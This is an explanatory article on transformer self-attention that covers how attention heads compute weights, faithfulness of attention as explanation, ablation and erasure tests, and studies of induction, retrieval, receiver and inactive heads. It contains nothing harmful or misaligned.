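# Self-attention weights, influential tokens and outlier dimensions in transformer models

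## How attention moves information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. The mixing operation, called self-attention, computes attention weights that set how much each position draws from every other. These weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, and people often treat the map as an explanation, assuming that the words with large weights are responsible for the output. Vaswani and colleagues also suggested that self-attention might make models easier to interpret. Whether it does depends on what a weight is and on the vectors that the weights mix. A few coordinates of those vectors take extreme values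 and also affect where attention goes.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text, and a lookup table supplies a vector of numbers for each token. If the text has T tokens and each vector has d numbers, the result is a table H with T rows, one per token, and d columns, one per dimension. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, d is 768, so a ten-token text becomes a 10 × 768 table. A token position's hidden state is its row after a given layer has changed it. In this literature, "outlier" can refer to an unusual row, an unusual column, or a single cell where the two meet.

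The network changes the table in steps and never changes its shape. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the steps for the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer contains two blocks, first an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and every block F does the same thing with its result:

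```
H_next = H + F(RMSNorm(H))
```

The addition is called the residual connection. Each block adds its output to the hidden state without replacing what was there, so the final hidden state is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows earlier work in treating this running sum, the "residual stream", as a shared communication channel in which any component can read what earlier components wrote, even from many layers before.

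RMSNorm rescales each row before a block reads it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper replacement for LayerNorm, the older method, which also subtracts the row's mean. For a row h with entries h₁ to h_d, the formula is

```
RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h),    RMS(h) = √( (h₁² + … + h_d²) / d )
```

where g_i is a learned scale for dimension i. Leaving that scale aside, every row comes out with length √d. Multiplying the whole row by ten therefore changes nothing. Making one entry very large changes a lot, though. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through as it is, while (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), so that one extreme dimension has squeezed the other three almost to zero. The 2017 transformer normalized the sum itself after every block. Llama-style models normalize only the copy that a block reads, and nothing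 rescales the running sum until the very end, which leaves room for individual values in it to grow very large.

The feed-forward block processes each row separately. It expands the row to three or four times its width, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to d numbers. In Llama the formula is W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)), where the W's are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. RMSNorm also works row by row. Attention is therefore the only part of the layer that moves information between token positions, which is largely why it appeals to people who want to know which tokens mattered.

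After the last block, one more RMSNorm and a learned matrix turn each row into a list of scores, or logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function (also used in attention, below) converts the scores to probabilities. The last row gives the prediction for the next token. To generate text, the system picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the whole computation.

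### One attention head, step by step

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. As an example, we can follow one head at "sat", the third position in the text "The cat sat". The model uses the final hidden state at this position to predict the fourth token.

The head first multiplies each normalized row by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. These vectors are shorter than the hidden state, with 64 numbers each in GPT-2 small. The query belongs to the position that receives information, while the key and the value belong to a position that supplies it. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that word order affects attention.

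Next comes the attention score between the receiving position i and a supplying position j:

```
score_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head
```

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the query and the key are long and point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_head. Vectors with more entries would then tend to produce scores of larger magnitude, pushing the softmax into a range where small gradients slow training. Dividing by √d_head brings the variance back to 1.

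A causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so no position can attend to later tokens. "The" can attend only to itself, "cat" to "The" and itself, and "sat" to all three tokens.

The softmax turns the remaining scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

```
α_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_n exp(score_in)      (n runs over positions up to i)
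```

Suppose that the three dot products at "sat" are 22.16, 8.80 and 0. With d_head = 64, the divisor is 8.

| Token | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 22.16 | 2.77 | 15.96 | 0.80 |
| cat | 8.80 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| sat | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The exponential amplifies differences between scores, so a gap of 1.67 between the first two makes one weight more than five times the other. Without the division by 8, "The" would have received all but about two millionths of the total weight.

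Finally the head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, 0.80 v_The + 0.15 v_cat + 0.05 v_sat. The block joins the results of all heads end to end and multiplies by an output matrix W_O, which returns a vector of d numbers for the residual connection to add to the hidden state of "sat". In matrix form, for one head, this is the formula of the 2017 paper plus the mask M:

```
A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_head + M ),    head output = A V
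```

A is a T × T table, and both of its axes are token axes. No dimension of the hidden state appears in it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, rewrite the block in a way that makes the division of labour clear. Cut W_O into one slice per head, and multiply each token's value vector by its head's slice. This gives a projected value vector ṽ_j, which is what the head would add to the hidden state if it attended to token j with weight 1. The block's output at position i is then simply

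```
o_i = Σ_heads Σ_j  α_ij · ṽ_j
```

The weights α combine rows along the token axis. The matrices W_V and W_O act along the dimension axis and determine what each row contributes.

### What a weight measures

An attention weight is a mixing coefficient in one head at one layer. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each query position sum to 1.

Because the weights always sum to 1, a head that finds nothing relevant must still distribute its full weight among the tokens. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the example gives −7.23, −8.90 and −10. Every key now matches the query badly, but the weights are still 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If all three scores are equal, each token gets a third of the weight, whether the common score is 50 or −50. The head can leave the hidden state unchanged only if the value vectors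 it mixes are close to zero or cancel one another. This is one reason researchers study attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention in many heads regardless of their meaning.

So the prediction may not depend on "The", despite its weight of 0.80. If ṽ_The is tiny, its weighted contribution is tiny too, and "cat" may contribute more with a weight of 0.15. GPT-2 small also has 144 heads, each with its own weight for the pair "sat" and "The", and later blocks can amplify, cancel or leave unused what any one head adds. The hidden state of "sat" also reaches the end of the network through the residual connection, which the attention weights don't include.

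It can also be unclear what a "token" in a heat map refers to. In the first layer, the row for "cat" holds information about "cat", but by the tenth, earlier layers have mixed in information from "The". A weight on that row then applies to the mixture. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) said in *ERASER* that this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

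Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An attention heat map can be plausible without being faithful. It is faithful if the tokens it marks are the ones the output depends on.

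Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that seems sensible but has little to do with the model's computation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the computation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although every map was unfaithful. Human judgement of an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because explanations lose information when they simplify, and they call for assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

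DeYoung and colleagues measured both properties on the same data. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed more closely with the passages human annotators had marked than did scores from LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. The results show that a method can do better on one property and worse on the other, but they are weak evidence about current language models, because the models tested were small classifiers from 2019 with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network.

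### Ablation by zero, by mean and by another input's value

Researchers can test what an output depends on with ablation, which means replacing part of the computation, such as the output of one head, and measuring how the prediction changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another input. Using the third kind of replacement is called resample ablation or activation patching.

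The choice matters because each replacement removes something different. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the text, zero ablation may show a large effect and mean ablation will show none. Both results are correct, because the model depends on the constant but the head carries no information about the particular text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation for isolating a specific task, since they leave constant background computation in place and keep the activations closer to their usual range. Zero ablation can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

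Patching in activations from another input can test the most specific questions. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Running "The Louvre is in" first, then inserting one component's value from that run into the Colosseum run, tests whether the component carries the identity of the landmark. Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location, stays fixed. The result therefore holds only for that contrast, and a component that handles English grammar will look unimportant. Resample ablation also differs from mean ablation by more than added noise, because mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many real ones in turn and averages their effects (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

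Two further problems affect all three kinds of ablation. First, removing any part of a network tends to do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each set of components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and feed-forward blocks, and count only the extra loss of accuracy. They used zero ablation for their main results and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Second, when an experimenter removes one head, another sometimes compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this restores about 70 percent of the lost effect, in which case a simple ablation would show only about 30 percent of the head's normal effect.

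### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Erasure tests apply the same idea to a ranking of tokens. Building on earlier work, DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard tests in their usual form. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its original prediction on input x, and let r be the tokens the explanation ranks highest.

```
comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
sufficiency       = m(x) − m(r alone)
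```

A faithful ranking should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and low on sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens leaves that confidence nearly intact. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model's confidence rose when the top-ranked tokens were removed.

Suppose that a model reads "The cat sat" and gives "on" a probability of 0.60. Ranking the tokens by the attention weights above puts "The" first. The probability is 0.57 without "The", so comprehensiveness is 0.03. With only "The", it is 0.02, so sufficiency is 0.58, and the ranking fails both tests. A ranking with "sat" first might do far better, even though "sat" received only 0.05 of the attention. These figures are invented, but DeYoung and colleagues use the same procedure. On longer texts, they repeat it for the top 1, 5, 10,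 20 and 50 percent of tokens, average the results and compare them with the results for a random ranking.

The two tests can pick out different sets, even for the same prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied their logic to individual feed-forward units and attention channels in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing thirteen of them changed a typical prediction, while eight were enough to produce it with all the others at that position set to zero.

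Current work often leaves the text unchanged and removes a token's contribution inside the model. Cunningham and Cirone set the projected value vectors of selected tokens to zero at every layer and record the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The selected tokens keep their positions and attention weights but contribute nothing to the attention output. This avoids feeding the model broken sentences but, like any zero ablation, produces unusual internal states.

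Both tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind heat maps in general. Text often violates it. If a review contains "awful" twice, deleting either one may change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that removes one token at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for components that duplicate each other's work, where removing one has little effect but removing both has a large one.

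## What the attention patterns of single heads show

An attention map is the table A of attention weights drawn as an image, with darker cells for larger weights. Each row belongs to a receiving (query) position and each column to a supplying (key) position, so the row for "sat" in the earlier example is 0.80, 0.15, 0.05. Every row sums to 1, but columns have no fixed total. A dark column means that many positions give large weights to the same token. In a model with a causal mask, the upper right half of the map is empty.

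A few shapes recur in the attention maps of single heads. A dark main diagonal means that each position attends mostly to itself. A dark line one cell below the diagonal means that each position attends to the previous token, and a vertical stripe marks a token that all later positions attend to.

Each head produces its own attention map for every input, so GPT-2 small produces 144 maps per text and Llama-3.1-8B produces 1,024. People often average these maps to get a single picture, but the average can be misleading. Suppose one of a layer's twelve heads gives 0.90 of its weight to the previous token and the other eleven give it 0.05 each. The average is 0.12, which hides that one head's strong focus on the previous token. An average can also show a pattern that no head has. If half of the heads attend only to the first token and half only to the previous one, the averaged map shows attention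 split evenly between the two. Researchers studying what attention does in a model therefore usually start with single heads.

### Positional and syntactic heads in BERT

Much of the early work used BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words. Each token in BERT can attend to tokens on both sides, so its maps have no empty half. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues collected the maps of all 144 heads in the base-sized model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. On average, four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

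Other heads followed grammatical relations. To find them, Clark and colleagues took the word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with newspaper text in which linguists had linked every word to the word it depends on, such as a direct object to its verb. BERT splits about 8 percent of words into several tokens, so they first added up the attention going to the pieces of a word and averaged the attention coming from them. The baseline was the best fixed offset, such as always guessing the word two places to the left.

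| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy, % | Best fixed offset, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The fourth row shows why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Always choosing the next word does as well as the head, so its 70 percent accuracy does not by itself show grammatical knowledge. The last row shows that no single head parses sentences. Another head, 5-4, linked mentions of the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and a name, with 65 percent accuracy. That was better than matching identical words (52 percent) and slightly worse than a system of hand-written rules (69 percent).

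These figures measure how well a map agrees with an annotation. Even if a head links objects to verbs, BERT might make the same predictions without it. Clark and colleagues examined influence in one case, attention to the separator token that BERT places at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10, this token received more than half of all attention. In head 8-10, the one for direct objects, words other than nouns attended mostly to it. Yet from layer 5 onwards, the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to these weights was very small, so changing them slightly would hardly have affected the output. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their own function does not apply. If so, the columns with the most attention in BERT's maps are among the least informative.

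### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, have the best-understood role. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. Researchers at Anthropic discovered these heads in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks, where they could work out the mechanism from the weight matrices. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in 34 models of different sizes.

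The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the text is "The Dursleys smiled. The Durs" and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". Then A is "Durs" and B is "leys".

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the current token's hidden state. For example, if "Durs" is at position 2 and "leys" is at position 3, the hidden state at position 3 then encodes that the current token is "leys" and the previous one is "Durs".

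In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 7 from the current token, "Durs". It computes its keys from the first head's output, so each key represents the token *before* its own position.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as represented in the key | Matches the query "Durs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | – | no |
| 2 | Durs | The | no |
| 3 | leys | Durs | yes |
| 4 | smiled | leys | no |
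| 5 | . | smiled | no |
| 6 | The | . | no |
| 7 | Durs | The | no |

The head puts most of its attention weight on position 3. The value vector at that position encodes "leys", and the output matrix maps it to a vector that raises the next-token logit of "leys".

The second head's attention map has a dark cell linking "Durs" to "leys". This attention weight depends on information about "Durs" that a head in an earlier layer put at the position of "leys", and very little on the token "leys" itself. The map doesn't show this dependence, so someone who sees only the map might conclude that the head responds to the token "leys".

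To find such heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues ran each model on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. With random tokens, the model can't rely on phrases it knows from training. On this input, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Only prefix matching is visible on the map, where it appears as a diagonal line well below the main one. If the sequence has 50 tokens, the line runs 49 cells below the main diagonal.

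Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural unit of log-loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which have too few layers for the two-step mechanism, showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could also include the preceding token's key, one-layer models improved too. This is expected if induction heads drive in-context learning, because the altered key does the job of the first head.

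They also removed heads from trained models. In small models consisting only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward blocks, in-context learning also clearly declined, but they considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the *main* cause, since feed-forward blocks may interact with them. They had no removal results for their full-scale models, so their argument there rested on timing and examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model passed both tests on random sequences. When given lines such as "purple snake: 2", it also attended to earlier lines of the same category (a color and an animal), with about 65 percent of its attention weight on the correct positions. Another head aligned English, French and German versions of a sentence, although its copying score was only 0.20,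 perhaps because later layers had to process its output further.

Later work has extended the removal test to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences with the outputs of all induction heads set to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had some other way of doing the task. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how the heads arise. It proves, for a simplified task and a modified transformer, that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. Only three of these dimensions account for the appearance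 of the head, and the time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

### Retrieval heads

An induction head needs an earlier copy of the current token. A model answering a question about a long document often has no such copy, but it still has to find the relevant passage and repeat parts of it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to look for the heads that do this. The experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

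While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model generates that same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

```
retrieval score of head h = |tokens of the needle that h copies| / |tokens of the needle|
```

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, which suggests that the heads form in pretraining and that later training changes them little.

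A head can score highly by attending to the right word at the right moment, even if other parts of the model copy the word into the answer. So Wu and colleagues masked the top-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score dropped below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores far less. As more of the top-scoring heads were masked, the mistakes changed from leaving out part of the needle, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park, to making up something fluent, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

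The effect of masking retrieval heads depends on the task. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking them reduced performance on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23 percent. It also reduced performance considerably when the model reasoned step by step, which requires referring back to the question and earlier steps. It made hardly any difference when the model answered exam questions directly, from what it had learned in training.

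A comparison with random heads is especially important when masking random heads also lowers accuracy. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) repeats the masking experiment on a model that reads long documents as images. Masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy on one benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, from 48.2 to 5.7 percent, while masking the same number of random heads lowered it to 32.2 percent. Removing that many heads of any kind therefore accounts for 16 of the 42.5 points lost, and the remaining 26.5 are the evidence that retrieval heads have a special role.

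An average score can also hide how much a head's behavior changes from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it for a typical token, but 238 of the 1,024 met it for at least one token. On average, only 28 percent of the heads that met it for either of two consecutive tokens met it for both.

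Lin and colleagues then tested whether the heads that usually score highest could replace the heads active at a given step. At each step they ran the model once, noted which heads were copying, masked those heads and generated the token again. This reduced accuracy far more than masking a similar number of top-scoring or random heads, and accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20. After about the first five heads were masked, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 began to copy when they had not before, but this was not enough to preserve the correct answer. The procedure is severe because it masks precisely the heads that attended to the token the model was about to write. The result shows that those heads were jointly necessary at that step, and it suggests that any fixed list of retrieval heads is incomplete.

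A head can also attend to the right tokens in a model that gets the answer wrong. *DySCO* (2026) reports this for a task in which the model follows a path through a graph, retrieving one connection at a time. As the context grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on single steps fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. The retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5 percent of the context at most steps, but the absolute amount of attention that all heads gave it had declined. A longer text adds tokens to the softmax, so a token's weight can shrink even if its rank stays the same. An attention map can therefore highlight the correct passage even when the model fails to use it.

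### Heads that single out sentences in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a token-by-token map of their output is too large to read. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes sentences instead. It uses DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads, and 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to hard mathematics problems.

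Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights between every pair of sentences, which gives a much smaller map. They measured how much attention each sentence receives from later text by taking the mean of its column below the diagonal, counting only sentences at least four apart. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but in some a few sentences received much more than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest, and called the top-ranking heads receiver heads. The ranking was fairly stable, with kurtosis on one half of the problems correlating at 0.67 with kurtosis on the other half. The 16 highest-ranking heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

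The sentences that received the most attention from receiver heads were mostly those that set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked a result. Sentences carrying out arithmetic received little. Bogdan and colleagues tested separately whether the highly attended sentences steer the solution. They had the model rewrite the solution 100 times from each sentence onwards and compared the final answers when the sentence was kept with those when a sentence of different meaning replaced it. Plans and expressions of doubt again came out as important, but self-checking sentences did not. Overall, the attention a sentence got from receiver heads correlated with its effect on later sentences at only 0.22.

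They also removed the heads themselves, on 32 problems with 16 attempts each. For every receiver head they took out, the control condition lost another head from the same layer, because receiver heads are more common in late layers. (In a few layers they had to remove so many that the two sets overlapped.)

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
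| none | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 removed, the gap between receiver and control heads was small, and the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping. Receiver heads were significantly more important only when 512 heads were removed, more than a quarter of the total (p = 0.02). Even then, removing control heads lost 27 points, compared with 36 for receiver heads. This evidence is much weaker than that for retrieval heads, because it concerns a large group and no individual receiver head has been shown to matter. Bogdan and colleagues add that a sentence's position in the text confounds their attention scores.

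*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which is about making a model's reasoning less useful for training other models to imitate it, treats the sentences that receive the most attention through receiver heads as the influential ones. Given a correlation of 0.22, many of these sentences may have little influence.

### Pruned and inactive heads

Researchers noticed the heads described so far because of their attention patterns. Pruning studies instead remove heads to see which ones a model can do without. Two studies from 2019 shaped later work. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used importance scores to decide which heads to remove. Voita and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a trainable gate to each head and penalized the model for keeping gates open. Both studies found that many heads could be removed with only a minor loss in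 performance.

In their review, Kadem and Zheng report that the heads with the highest average attention in Michel and colleagues' study weren't necessarily the most important, and that some could be removed with negligible effect. Every head distributes the same total attention, so "high attention" can only mean that a head concentrates its weight on a few tokens. A head with a sharp attention pattern, then, isn't necessarily influential. Voita and colleagues' results suggest a qualification, since they found that specialized heads contribute the most and the rest can be pruned.

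*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test for large language models, covering 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier work had called a head dormant if it attends mainly to the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues pointed out that a head can be inactive in other ways, for example by spreading its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. They compared 12 criteria based on attention weights, value vectors or the size of the head's output. For each input, they set the heads selected by a criterion to zero and recorded how many they could remove before accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, changed by more than 1 percent.

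Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified 4.61 percent as removable on average, compared with 12.18 percent for the best of the other criteria for each model. The most reliable criterion was the average length of a head's output vector relative to other heads in the same layer, which came first for 8 of the 14 models. The gap between the attention criterion and the best alternative was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned version, 19.5 percent of heads were removable by the best criterion and 1.5 percent by attention to the first token, so many of the heads that looked dormant on the attention map were necessary. In three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, the attention criterion did slightly better than the alternatives.

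The attention criterion was also unstable across tasks. When the researchers set its threshold to select 15 percent of heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, the selected heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Selecting heads by the length of their output vectors gave similar layers on both tasks.

A head was "inactive" only on a particular input, and the set of zeroed heads changed between inputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. The choice of benchmark also limits the result. Wu and colleagues had found that Mistral could answer MMLU questions directly almost as well without its retrieval heads, which it needed to find a sentence in a long document. Some of the 12 percent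 may therefore be heads that perform tasks the benchmark doesn't test.

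## Whether high attention means high influence

People take an attention heat map to mean that, among the tokens a head or layer attends to, those with large weights affect the output more than those with small weights. Removing whole heads tests a coarser claim. Researchers disputed the claim about individual tokens in 2019 with experiments on small text classifiers, and later tests on language models and image generators use many of the same ideas.

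### Classifiers with one attention layer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, drew their main conclusions from BiLSTM classifiers, not transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running state after each word. A BiLSTM combines one LSTM that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so its hidden state h_t at word t can hold information about the whole text. An attention layer gives each word a weight α_t, and the model predicts from the weighted sum of the hidden states:

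```
prediction = σ( θ · Σ_t α_t h_t )
```

Here θ is a learned vector and σ converts the result to a probability. The model has one set of attention weights per text, and no residual connection carries information around the attention layer. Both properties make attention easier to use as an explanation here than in a transformer with hundreds of heads.

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on tasks that included judging the sentiment of movie reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

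### Agreement with gradients and with deletion

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures. The gradient is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted the word and measured the change in the output as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and that of "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

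Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's τ compares two rankings by looking at every pair of words:

```
τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs
```

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose three words are ranked "The", "cat", "sat" by attention and "cat", "The", "sat" by the effect of deleting each one. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

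The table gives mean values for some of the datasets. For tasks with two classes, it shows the texts in the class coded 0.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
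| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all datasets, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders. An averaging encoder passes each word's vector separately through the same small layer, so h_t depends only on word t. The attention layer on top is the same as for the BiLSTMs.

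The agreement is poor mainly for the BiLSTM, whose hidden states mix information from different words, which suggests that this mixing is the problem. If gradients were useless as a measure of importance, or if hundreds of irrelevant words made τ too noisy, the agreement should be poor for both encoders. Transformers' hidden states also mix information from different words, so the BiLSTM results are more relevant to them.

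However, some of the agreement between attention and gradients in averaging encoders follows from the architecture. Word t affects the output only through α_t h_t, so the gradient at word t contains α_t as a factor. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because the model recomputes its attention weights after a word is deleted. These scores also agreed with attention more for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM, with τ about 0.375 higher on average. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either did with BiLSTM attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one dataset.

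### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. The median change in the output was small, even in many texts where one word had a large weight.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but leave the output almost the same. They allowed the output to change by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For a large share of the texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was near this maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial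 weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both.

Such weights are easy to find because the output of a two-way classification depends on a single number, the weighted average of the scores θ · h_t. An average IMDB review has 179 words and hence 179 weights. These have to satisfy only two equations, one that makes them sum to 1 and one that keeps the weighted average the same, so they can vary in 177 directions as long as none becomes negative. If the BiLSTM has also encoded the negative sentiment in most of the hidden states, the scores are nearly equal and almost any weights give nearly the same prediction.

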